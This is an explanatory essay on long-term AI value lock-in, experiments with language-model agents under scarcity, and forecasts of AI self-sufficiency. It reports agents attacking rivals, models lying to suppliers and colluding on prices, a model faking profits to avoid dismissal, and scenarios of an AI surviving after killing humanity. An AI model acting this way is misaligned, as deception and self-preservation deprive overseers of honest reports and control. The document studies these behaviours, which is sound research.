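An agent can also learn that the world isn't made of the things its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and it may not know how to apply its goal.

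De Blanc also tested a way to translate goals in a much simpler case. A robot's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as having four positions. It then learns there are five. His program looks for a translation between the old and new models that makes their predictions about the robot's movements and what it will see match as closely as possible. It matches the old right-hand end with the new one, so the robot's goal is still to stand there. The new middle position has no exact match, so the program splits it about equally between the two old middle positions.

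The method works here because the two models have nearly the same structure. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

A goal such as "keep humanity alive" could be harder to interpret, even if its wording were perfectly preserved. Over a million years, people might edit their genes, move into computers or spend centuries in hibernation. The institution would have to decide which of them counted as human and whether a stored mind that nobody was running counted as alive. It could ask its original judge, but the founders may never have considered the question, and the judge's answer might depend on how someone explained it.

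### What could still destroy the institution

To keep its goals in force, the institution also has to survive. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that it begins with uncontested military and economic power. AGI systems loyal to it do all its essential work, so nobody can bring it down by refusing to cooperate. These systems also watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or leaving for space without permission. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could in principle replace all humans with loyal machines, but that stability would require nothing so extreme.

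They consider natural disasters a minor threat. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten human civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines with nuclear power or enough stored energy could wait for the dust to clear. The institution would also keep copies of everything it needed to rebuild, stored in many places, eventually including other solar systems.

Finnveden and colleagues name three things that could still end it:

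- an alien civilisation at least as powerful as the institution
- the end of usable resources
- an event that affects the whole universe, such as a Big Rip, in which the expansion of space tears everything apart

They think aliens are the most likely of these to disrupt a locked-in future, though probably not for billions of years. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are less sure about keeping AI systems' goals stable than about storing information or defending the institution.

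In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have made it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen neighbouring galaxies. An institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet an outside rival again, but it would also have no way to get more resources.

### Copies and rivals with conflicting goals

Copying an agent doesn't guarantee that the copies will cooperate. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate it closely, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But as Finnveden and colleagues point out, people want things for themselves, so copies of one person could end up fighting each other. If each copy of Stalin wanted to be in charge, the regime would probably be unstable. AI systems with a shared goal would avoid this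 problem, as long as they agreed on what the goal meant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that colonies that will be too far apart to consult each other could agree in advance on a procedure for settling any differences if they meet again.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and that software "rots" even though it doesn't age. Firms' values change partly because firms can't bring back their founders exactly as they were. An old version of a program can run unchanged, but it becomes less useful as the world around it changes. Hanson's software example therefore applies most strongly to an institution that has to keep adapting.

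Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether natural selection would start again if there were many undying institutions with conflicting values. It could, even if no institution ever changed its goals, much as it does among Hanson's competing colonists. MacAskill's paper suggests that rivals might prevent this by signing treaties and building AI systems to enforce them, or that defence might be so much easier than attack that each could keep what it had. Either could preserve several sets of values at once, but not necessarily in the proportions anyone wanted.

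### What it takes to keep checking

Storing the goals uses very little energy. Suppose the computer in the earlier example keeps seven copies of each bit and erases one check result per stored bit every day. At room temperature, the Landauer limit for doing this for a trillion years is about 6 × 10¹⁰ joules, roughly the energy in a tonne and a half of oil. Today's computers typically use a billion times the limit, but even then the total is less than the Sun gives off in a millionth of a second.

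Running the institution could take a lot of energy. If three systems make every decision independently, thinking uses three times as much energy. Supervisors, tests and restored judges use more. An agent with a finite store of free energy has to give up some of what it could have achieved to check that it is still pursuing the right goal. As the store runs down, the agent may have an incentive to check less.

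Long periods of sleep would save energy, but no one would replace copies lost during them. If each copy had a 1% chance of being lost each year, an agent that slept for 1,000 years with 12 copies would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that any copy survived. It would need much more durable copies or machines that stayed awake to maintain them.

### Whether lock-in could begin soon

An institution doesn't have to be able to last a trillion years when it starts. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for 10 years and uses the time to find a way to hold on for another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 37 of them cover more than a trillion years. With a 99% chance of getting through each one, the government has about a 69% chance of lasting that long.

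MacAskill thinks AGI could make such an institution possible within the lifetimes of people alive today. Leaders could build AI systems to enforce a constitution, live indefinitely themselves, and choose the values of the new minds they create. The first groups to settle other stars might also be able to hold them permanently. He expects about a third of the present variance in how valuable the future could be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. These are personal estimates, and MacAskill says in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his 2025 paper, that he is "not very confident" that the events behind them will occur.

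Tomasik thinks values may eventually become fixed, but only after they have changed a great deal. Computers make goals easier to copy exactly but also easier to edit, so AGI could speed up drift unless someone worked hard to prevent it. If he is right, the goals an institution preserves perfectly for a trillion years might include nothing that people value today.

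## How present AI agents behave when simulated resources run short

Researchers have begun to test what today's AI agents do when simulated food, fish or energy runs short, though nobody can run an experiment on an agent that lasts a trillion years. The agents are language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text, and a program repeatedly prompts them for their next action. Most of the studies date from 2025 and 2026, and many are small.

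### Agents that need energy to live

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. Each agent lives on a 30-by-30 grid. It uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 by stepping onto an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also use 150 units to produce offspring, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions list these rules but don't set a goal or tell the agent to survive.

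When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being prompted to. Masumori and Ikegami describe this in words and graphs but give no overall rate of sharing. In runs of 1,000 steps, GPT-4o shared often and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini kept trying to reproduce and shared little.

To test extreme scarcity, researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They repeated the test after adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied half the time and every other model always complied. The researchers then put a poison zone in the way and warned the agents that stepping on it would soon kill them.

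| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Complied despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

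Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model. With six trials, a gap between the two wordings as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8% of the time even if the wording made no difference.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, but the results don't fit a single survival drive that is stronger in some models than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials, yet it always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison, but it usually gave energy away while starving. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so model size doesn't explain the attacks either, although the paper suggests it does.

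Refusing the poison may not show that a model preferred survival to the task. The models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, so they may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure could have refused because dying would stop it from getting there.

### Shared reserves

An agent can also ruin itself without attacking anyone, by using up a resource it shares with others. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, most groups of language models failed to preserve a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem on three newer models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

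Four copies of one model needed a total of 11 kilowatt-hours a night from a shared energy reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve's future capacity. The agents could not communicate. The main conditions differed only in refill rate, so the most the reserve could replace in a day ranged from 9.17 to 13.75 kilowatt-hours.

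All three models preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough to meet demand. At the slowest refill rate, they requested about 21% more than the reserve could replace, even at its maximum, and it fell below half of its capacity by rounds 5 to 7 of 24. They could have avoided this by switching off flexible demand.

For comparison, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely selfish optimisers would do. Optimisers that valued each round 5% less than the one before would preserve the reserve, but those that valued it 10% less would run it down. In the harshest condition, the optimisers' reserve would be on average 58% below the level at which it refills best. Grok-4.3's reserve was also 58% below that level, Gemini's 46% and GPT's 39%.

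At a discount of 10% a day, a reward a year away is worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the same reward today, which is far too steep a discount for an agent that needs to plan over trillions of years. The models may not have been that impatient, though. None of them could see how much the others were taking, and an agent that expects its neighbours to drain the reserve has a reason, like the rivals racing for the Sun, to draw on it first.

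In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a way to restrain each other. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. They can propose and vote on laws, written as short programs, that can limit catches, move savings or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

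When fish were plentiful, the group lasted without anyone starving in 75% of runs with lawmaking, compared with 52.5% without it, although this difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units, exactly enough for four agents, and lawmaking raised the success rate only from zero to 2.5%, or one run in 40.

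The agents often proposed expelling someone but almost never agreed to it. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of these laws passed. Rehm then replayed one such law to voters in a controlled test. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion was due in a later round.

In the harshest version, a starting store of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at length gave the same success rate, but all eleven successful groups expelled someone. A modest reserve therefore let groups keep agents they could not otherwise have supported, provided the others voted to share it.

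Other simulations suggest that scarcity doesn't always make agents harsher. In Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli's *The Energy Society* (2026), five small models use up energy whenever they produce text and earn more by answering exam questions. When told to maximise their own energy, they never donated any in the standard version. When told to maximise the group's energy, one model donated on 29% of its turns, and nearly all the group's gifts went to the two largest models, which kept running out. After the researchers halved the number of available jobs, the first figure stayed at zero and the second fell only to 24%, so the stated goal mattered far more than the shortage. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation with limited resources and lifespans, agents developed cooperative norms and divided up work.

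### Businesses that can go bankrupt

Some longer simulations give an agent running costs instead of hunger. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The agent must pay $2 a day, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The best model on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, finishes with an average of $15,515. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

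The starting money alone would cover the fee for 250 days, so the scarcity is mild. All three of the newer models still lied to suppliers. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier about its previous distributor's prices, quoting each at about 79% of what it had really paid. Under the instructions, the company would judge the agent solely on its final bank balance. That is enough to explain the lying without any threat of ruin, but it doesn't make lying inevitable, because GPT-6 Astra earned more under the same rules and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

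Behaviour can also change between versions of a model. In a variant where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

A high final balance can hide all this. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending simulation, notes that final results do little to explain why an agent succeeds or fails. For example, in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money, three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of about $203. Over three days, the best way to conserve money was to do very little, and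 such a short test can't distinguish a patient agent from an idle one.

### A drive, a story or a matter of wording

Masumori and Ikegami think that models absorb a survival drive from human writing. But a model might instead be continuing a familiar kind of story, in which starving characters fight over food, without any lasting preference of its own, or its choices might depend on small details of the instructions. A real drive should persist across different tasks and wordings, while imitation should weaken when the situation stops resembling a familiar story.

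The best evidence on how wording affects agents comes from Rehm, who showed models the same law and fishery thousands of times and changed only a short note. Depending on the note, agents approved their own removal between 2.5% and 91% of the time. The notes Rehm compared in detail gave results within 9 percentage points of each other when fish were plentiful, but nearly 90 points apart in the harshest version. Scarcity may therefore make agents easier to sway, which is worrying if other agents write the notes.

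Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept their instructions the same and still saw the agents begin to overdraw as the refill rate fell, so the wording of the instructions can't explain all of the behavior. But the agents could have done this without a built-in drive, since the instructions told each one to keep its own power on.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence for something like a drive to survive. The researchers told an AI financial manager that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses. All four models tested reported accurately in profitable years, but by the third year of losses, three of them invented a profit in four runs out of five. The researchers also identified a pattern of activity linked to self-preservation inside a model, and could adjust this kind of misconduct by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

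So the behaviour depends partly on the model's internal state. But this doesn't show whether the model has a drive or is role-playing, because a model playing a desperate character might produce the same pattern. Another of Lu and colleagues' tests gives some reason to suspect role-play. They asked models for one thought to show users and a hidden one that would guide their actions. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Asking for a hidden thought may itself suggest that the character has something to hide.

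*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that cooperation in groups of agents dropped early and then levelled off, as it does in human groups, but the mix of more and less cooperative individuals did not match. If the models are imitating people, they are therefore not reproducing the behaviour of each individual. Accurate reasoning about a shared resource is also not always enough to sustain it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), some groups with a dominant agent and misleading information collapsed even though their models answered questions about the situation accurately.

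A better test of imitation would keep Masumori and Ikegami's energy rules but describe energy as points in an account, without mentioning death or killing. They replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" and saw similar behaviour, but they kept the rule that an agent without energy dies. So far, the experiments give good evidence that the stated goal and the wording shape how agents respond to scarcity, but only weak evidence for a general drive to survive.

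### From a simulated year to a million

These experiments provide almost no evidence about how an agent would behave over a million years. Masumori and Ikegami's starving agents had enough energy for at most about 20 steps. Rehm's fishery lasted 12 rounds, and even Vending-Bench covers only one year.

Besides being short, these tests kept the models fixed, so values couldn't drift slowly and agents couldn't redesign themselves. Most of the agents took their goals from a few lines of instructions, whereas a long-lived agent has final goals of its own. The two starving agents in Masumori and Ikegami's test had no chance to build up a store first. Agents in some of the other simulations could save for a shortage over a few dozen rounds at most, while an agent that owned a star would have billions of years to prepare.

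The results matter more for a long-lived agent's early years than for its later years. People who build a lasting institution from descendants of today's models may preserve habits that nobody has tested under real shortages.

### Whether needing upkeep could teach an agent to care

Some researchers think that the right kind of scarcity could make agents kinder. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, propose building agents that must maintain themselves in order to go on existing. Their argument runs as follows:

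1. An agent with a body is part of the world, so events can damage its senses, its limbs and the machinery it thinks with.
2. Some damage is permanent, and an agent that does nothing drifts towards it. The agent therefore needs a drive to maintain itself.
3. Over the long term, the best way to do this in an unpredictable world is to keep many possible futures within its control.
4. Other agents can open up or close off those futures, so it pays to keep reliable partners in good condition.
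5. The agent comes to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and so to care for them.

The third step uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. It is based on

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the next state of the world and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did. An agent with four equally likely actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes scores 2 bits. A dead agent scores zero, because nothing it could do makes any difference.

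Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a framework but have not tested it themselves. As support, they cite an earlier experiment in which two simulated agents both had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. Agents that could see their partner's condition but were not affected by it did not help. They began to help only when the partner's distress counted as part of their own drive. However, the experiment also shows that being vulnerable and seeing a partner in need were not enough to make the agents help. The designers had to build in the link between one agent's distress and the other's drive.

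The last step of the argument is also weak. An agent has reason to look after a partner while that partner is useful, but nobody has shown that it would go on caring for one it no longer needed. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit their claim about cooperation to settings where agents depend on each other enough. They also admit that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being switched off, though they think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Masumori and Ikegami's agents needed energy and could die, and some killed others to get it. This isn't a fair test of the proposal, because those models had not learned how to behave by living in a world where they needed each other.

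One of the paper's co-authors, Alex Kiefer, doubts that a simulated body would be enough. Kiefer (2025), *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that the actions of living things arise from random fluctuations in their own matter, whereas digital computers suppress such fluctuations in their hardware. On his view, real desire and care need "mortal" computation, in which the software exists only as long as one particular piece of hardware does.

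If Kiefer is right, an agent that can truly care would be badly suited to a very long life, because it could not restore itself from a backup or use digital error correction to keep its goals intact. Even if simulated needs can teach a digital agent to care, it is no longer very vulnerable once it has copies around many stars and machines to repair them. Any care it learned from needing others would have to last after it stopped needing them.

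## How long AI will need human labour to keep running

Today's AI systems can't keep running for long without people, who mine the minerals for their chips, run the chip factories and maintain the power stations. This gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to keep humans alive, at least until machines can do the same work.

### Why killing everyone could be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that if everyone died, the AI would probably doom itself too. Its data centres draw power from a grid that people operate and repair. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies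 at each step, in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of their engineers, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

A clever enough AI might work out how to keep itself running without human labour. But AI Impacts argues that if it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. If it practised beforehand, people would have a good chance of noticing, because it is much easier to detect an AI running a chip factory than an AI lying about its goals. This assumes that the AI cares about the long term. One that doesn't might destroy itself along with everyone else, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

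Critics reply that the AI wouldn't need a chip industry straight away. Suppose everyone dies, but one chip survives with an AI on it as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, along with a solar panel and two crude robots that the AI controls remotely. It could scavenge chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centres, and run another copy of itself on each chip. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the robots kept them cool and free of dust. The robots could also repair each other. Eventually the copies could build a chip industry much simpler than ours, which companies have designed to keep costs low. For example, they could draw circuits with electron beams, a method too slow for most mass production but which needs much simpler machines.

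The supply of old chips would still set a deadline. If half of the remaining chips failed every 20 years, 100 million of them would fall to about 100,000 in 200 years. If half failed every six years, this would take only 60 years.

The critics' scenario also depends on the AI being small and having its own power supply. The grid would probably fail within days or weeks if nobody ran it, and an AI that needed a large data centre would shut down before its robots could achieve much. Today's leading models need far more hardware than one chip and a solar panel, so AI Impacts is probably right about them. But a more efficient AI could survive without running the whole modern economy if it could keep enough existing equipment working while it learned to make more.

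### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She means a set of AI systems, with all the chips, factories, robots and power supplies they need, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Growth would stop only when they approached hard physical limits.

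Just to keep running, AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power stations, buildings and chips. They could run some extra copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but further growth would require more hardware. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes robots mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power stations. As supplies ran out, the systems would have to find new materials and sources of energy. They might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

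An AI that could do all this would still not be self-sufficient if people ran the power stations and it had too few robots to take over. Cotra expects the delay between gaining these abilities and becoming self-sufficient to be short, because AI companies and chip makers will want to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would hold them back by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI can replace the last few human workers.

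### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. They debated their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026.

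Lee bases his forecast partly on his reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship was delivering lunches with wheeled robots that travelled at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held it back. He also points to Waymo's driverless cars, whose software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Getting from there to a usable service took much longer than simple extrapolation would have suggested.

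### Hands and brains

Humanoid robots already exist, but Cotra and Lee disagree about why they aren't more useful. Lee emphasises their bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the bigger problem is the robots' brains, as she believes it was with self-driving cars.

If Cotra is right, better AI should make existing robots much more capable, and in the autumn of 2026 it did. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done, and other models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

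Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds the same trend across many tests. The leading system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival from 2024 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Most of the recent jump came from two general language models, which performed much better than expected from their coding skills. Playground suspects AI companies have begun training their models specifically to control robots.

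There is also some evidence that robots need less of a sense of touch than people expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he "wildly underestimated" robots with only cameras and simple grippers. He had thought turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned to do both from video demonstrations. However, in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) say the key-turning robot was about five times slower than a person. They found no demonstration that it could open other locks.

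Delicate work remains hard for robots. Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 model in mid-2026. A humanoid with multi-fingered hands running the model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and completed a dustpan task in 32%.

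In November, the company announced a successor. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movements. Its success rates on more than 200 tasks were 30 to 100% higher than those of earlier versions. If the light-bulb task improved by that much, the robot would now succeed 47 to 72% of the time.

Humanoids running the new model also worked on live Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where they picked metal parts out of bins and sorted them into trays for each car, with a 96% success rate. *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) notes that a human worker makes almost no errors at this job and that a 4% failure rate matters on a car line. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind has not disclosed the length of the trial, the number of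 attempts or the speed of the line.

Reliability matters even more when no person can step in. If a job has 50 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, and any failure ruins the job, a robot will finish it only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 95% of the time. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that some warehouse robots already reach 99% and possibly 99.9%, but these robots do simple work in places that companies can design around them.

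Language models are also slow when they control robots. GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to think about its next movement (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). It is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model of its own in case the connection failed. Playground found that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in one set of real-robot tests, taking about 30 minutes and costing about $115 per completed task. If progress continues at the pace since September, in a year the best model would complete nine in ten, taking three minutes and costing $12 per completed task. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would complete only about a quarter.

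So far, the evidence favours Cotra's view on the importance of better models, which have made robots much more capable even without humanlike hands. But these tests measure whether a robot can do a task, and Lee's other main objection is that it must keep doing the task for years.

### Repair and the number of robots

A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, sending it back to the factory. Once production is steady, the number of working robots is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. A factory that makes 10,000 robots a year can keep 100,000 running if they last ten years, but fewer than 200 if they last a week.

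Cotra asks whether we could simply extrapolate production if robots' bodies were good enough and output doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, factories would make about 10 million robots in ten years and 100 million in a little over 13. This roughly fits her forecast, since she thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Their views of production are therefore fairly close, and they disagree mainly about whether today's robots are already good enough to be the starting point.

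Trade restrictions could slow robot production. China makes many of the robots that could run Western companies' software, and the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*.

A self-sufficient AI would also need robots that can repair other machines, including each other. In February 2026, this was among the least advanced kinds of robot work that Rivière and Denain examined. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight and visibility is poor. In the best demonstration of flat-pack furniture assembly, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing. However, the Chinese battery maker CATL had humanoid robots plugging connectors into battery packs, with a claimed reliability of 99% at human speed. Robots can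 do some difficult steps very well when they repeat the same one all day, but a repair worker faces a different fault each time.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. An AI could face the same problem even if it had read everything ever published.

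Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will also be able to learn an unfamiliar job by reading about it, doing it badly and improving. Lee isn't sure the profits will be large. He assumes that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and that the remaining people mostly fix problems, so replacing them might save their salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra responds that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and that automation would help companies build more factories if skilled workers are hard to find.

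Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, it had five practice attempts and could keep only its own notes and code. It then tried the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 final attempts, and the next two models succeeded in 43 and 41.

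GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano and fitted every part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But across 90 attempts, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Five practice attempts and some notes are therefore enough for some jobs, but not for others that most people find easy. We can't tell from this test whether a model could learn to run a chip factory, where mistakes are expensive and a fault may take weeks to appear.

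### How many people would still have to work

Many essential jobs are scattered across the world. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be in Chile to do the other 1%. Lee therefore thinks a society run by AI would need tens of millions of human workers long after machines did most of the work, though he isn't confident of the number. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of people would be enough, alongside millions of robots.

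Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If machines took over 99% of that work and the rest could be shared out efficiently, hundreds of thousands of people would still be needed. Travel between sites and growth in the AI population would raise that number, while a simpler supply chain would lower it. Reducing it to thousands would require automating at least 99.9% of the work or redesigning the industry so that it depended on far fewer sites.

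Work scattered across many places is especially hard for robots that have learned a job in only one. Rivière and Denain call this problem "transfer" and consider it the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use robots trained for a particular task and setting. The new rooms in Artificial Analysis's test are a step towards measuring transfer, but simulated rooms are much less varied than real mines and crawl spaces.

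### Routes that need no humanoid robots

Lee expects companies to prefer cheap, specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, over humanoids. People would bring these robots parts and repair them. He thinks this arrangement could automate 95 to 99% of a job while leaving people essential, so he would treat rapid growth in humanoids as a sign that he was wrong. Even humanoids with poor hands might do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

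Cotra also takes seriously a route that skips industrial robots. Superintelligent systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she imagines AI eventually running inside machines similar to bacteria, built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This would remove the need for specialised mines and chip factories. Progress along this route would also be hard to forecast, because it couldn't be measured by counting humanoid robots.

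Lee compares human bodies to birds. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic might never match a hand that heals after a cut. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find another method, but thinks developing it could take decades. Tiny self-copying machines are possible, since bacteria are an example, but that doesn't establish how long it would take to design one that could run an AI.

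### What living in space would add

A very long-lived agent can't depend on Earth's industry forever. A radio message from Earth would take at least four years to reach a probe in another solar system, and the probe would have to make its own spare parts. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people. The table uses the paper's grouping, and the last column describes how living in space would change each group.

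| Group | Number | Examples | What changes in space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | self-repair, spare parts, self-replication | no factories or scrap to start from, and radiation damages chips |
| Managing resources | 3 | energy supply, finding materials | plenty of sunlight near a star, but materials must come from moons or asteroids |
| Sensing and recognition | 2 | sight, touch, detecting chemicals | fewer people and animals to avoid, but different hazards |
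| Learning and adaptation | 4 | applying old skills to new problems | less human experience to learn from |
| Communication and cooperation | 5 | messages between agents, ethical judgement | long delays, and little contact with human society |

Yamakawa asked early versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve with different amounts of human help. In four of five runs, the rated difficulty rose as help decreased. It was highest for AI alone in space, which would probably need more than a century, while AI with full human support might need several decades. The other run, the second with Gemini, gave the opposite order, with AI in space becoming self-sufficient within a few decades. Because Gemini gave opposite answers in different runs, these ratings are very weak evidence, and Yamakawa warns against trusting them much.

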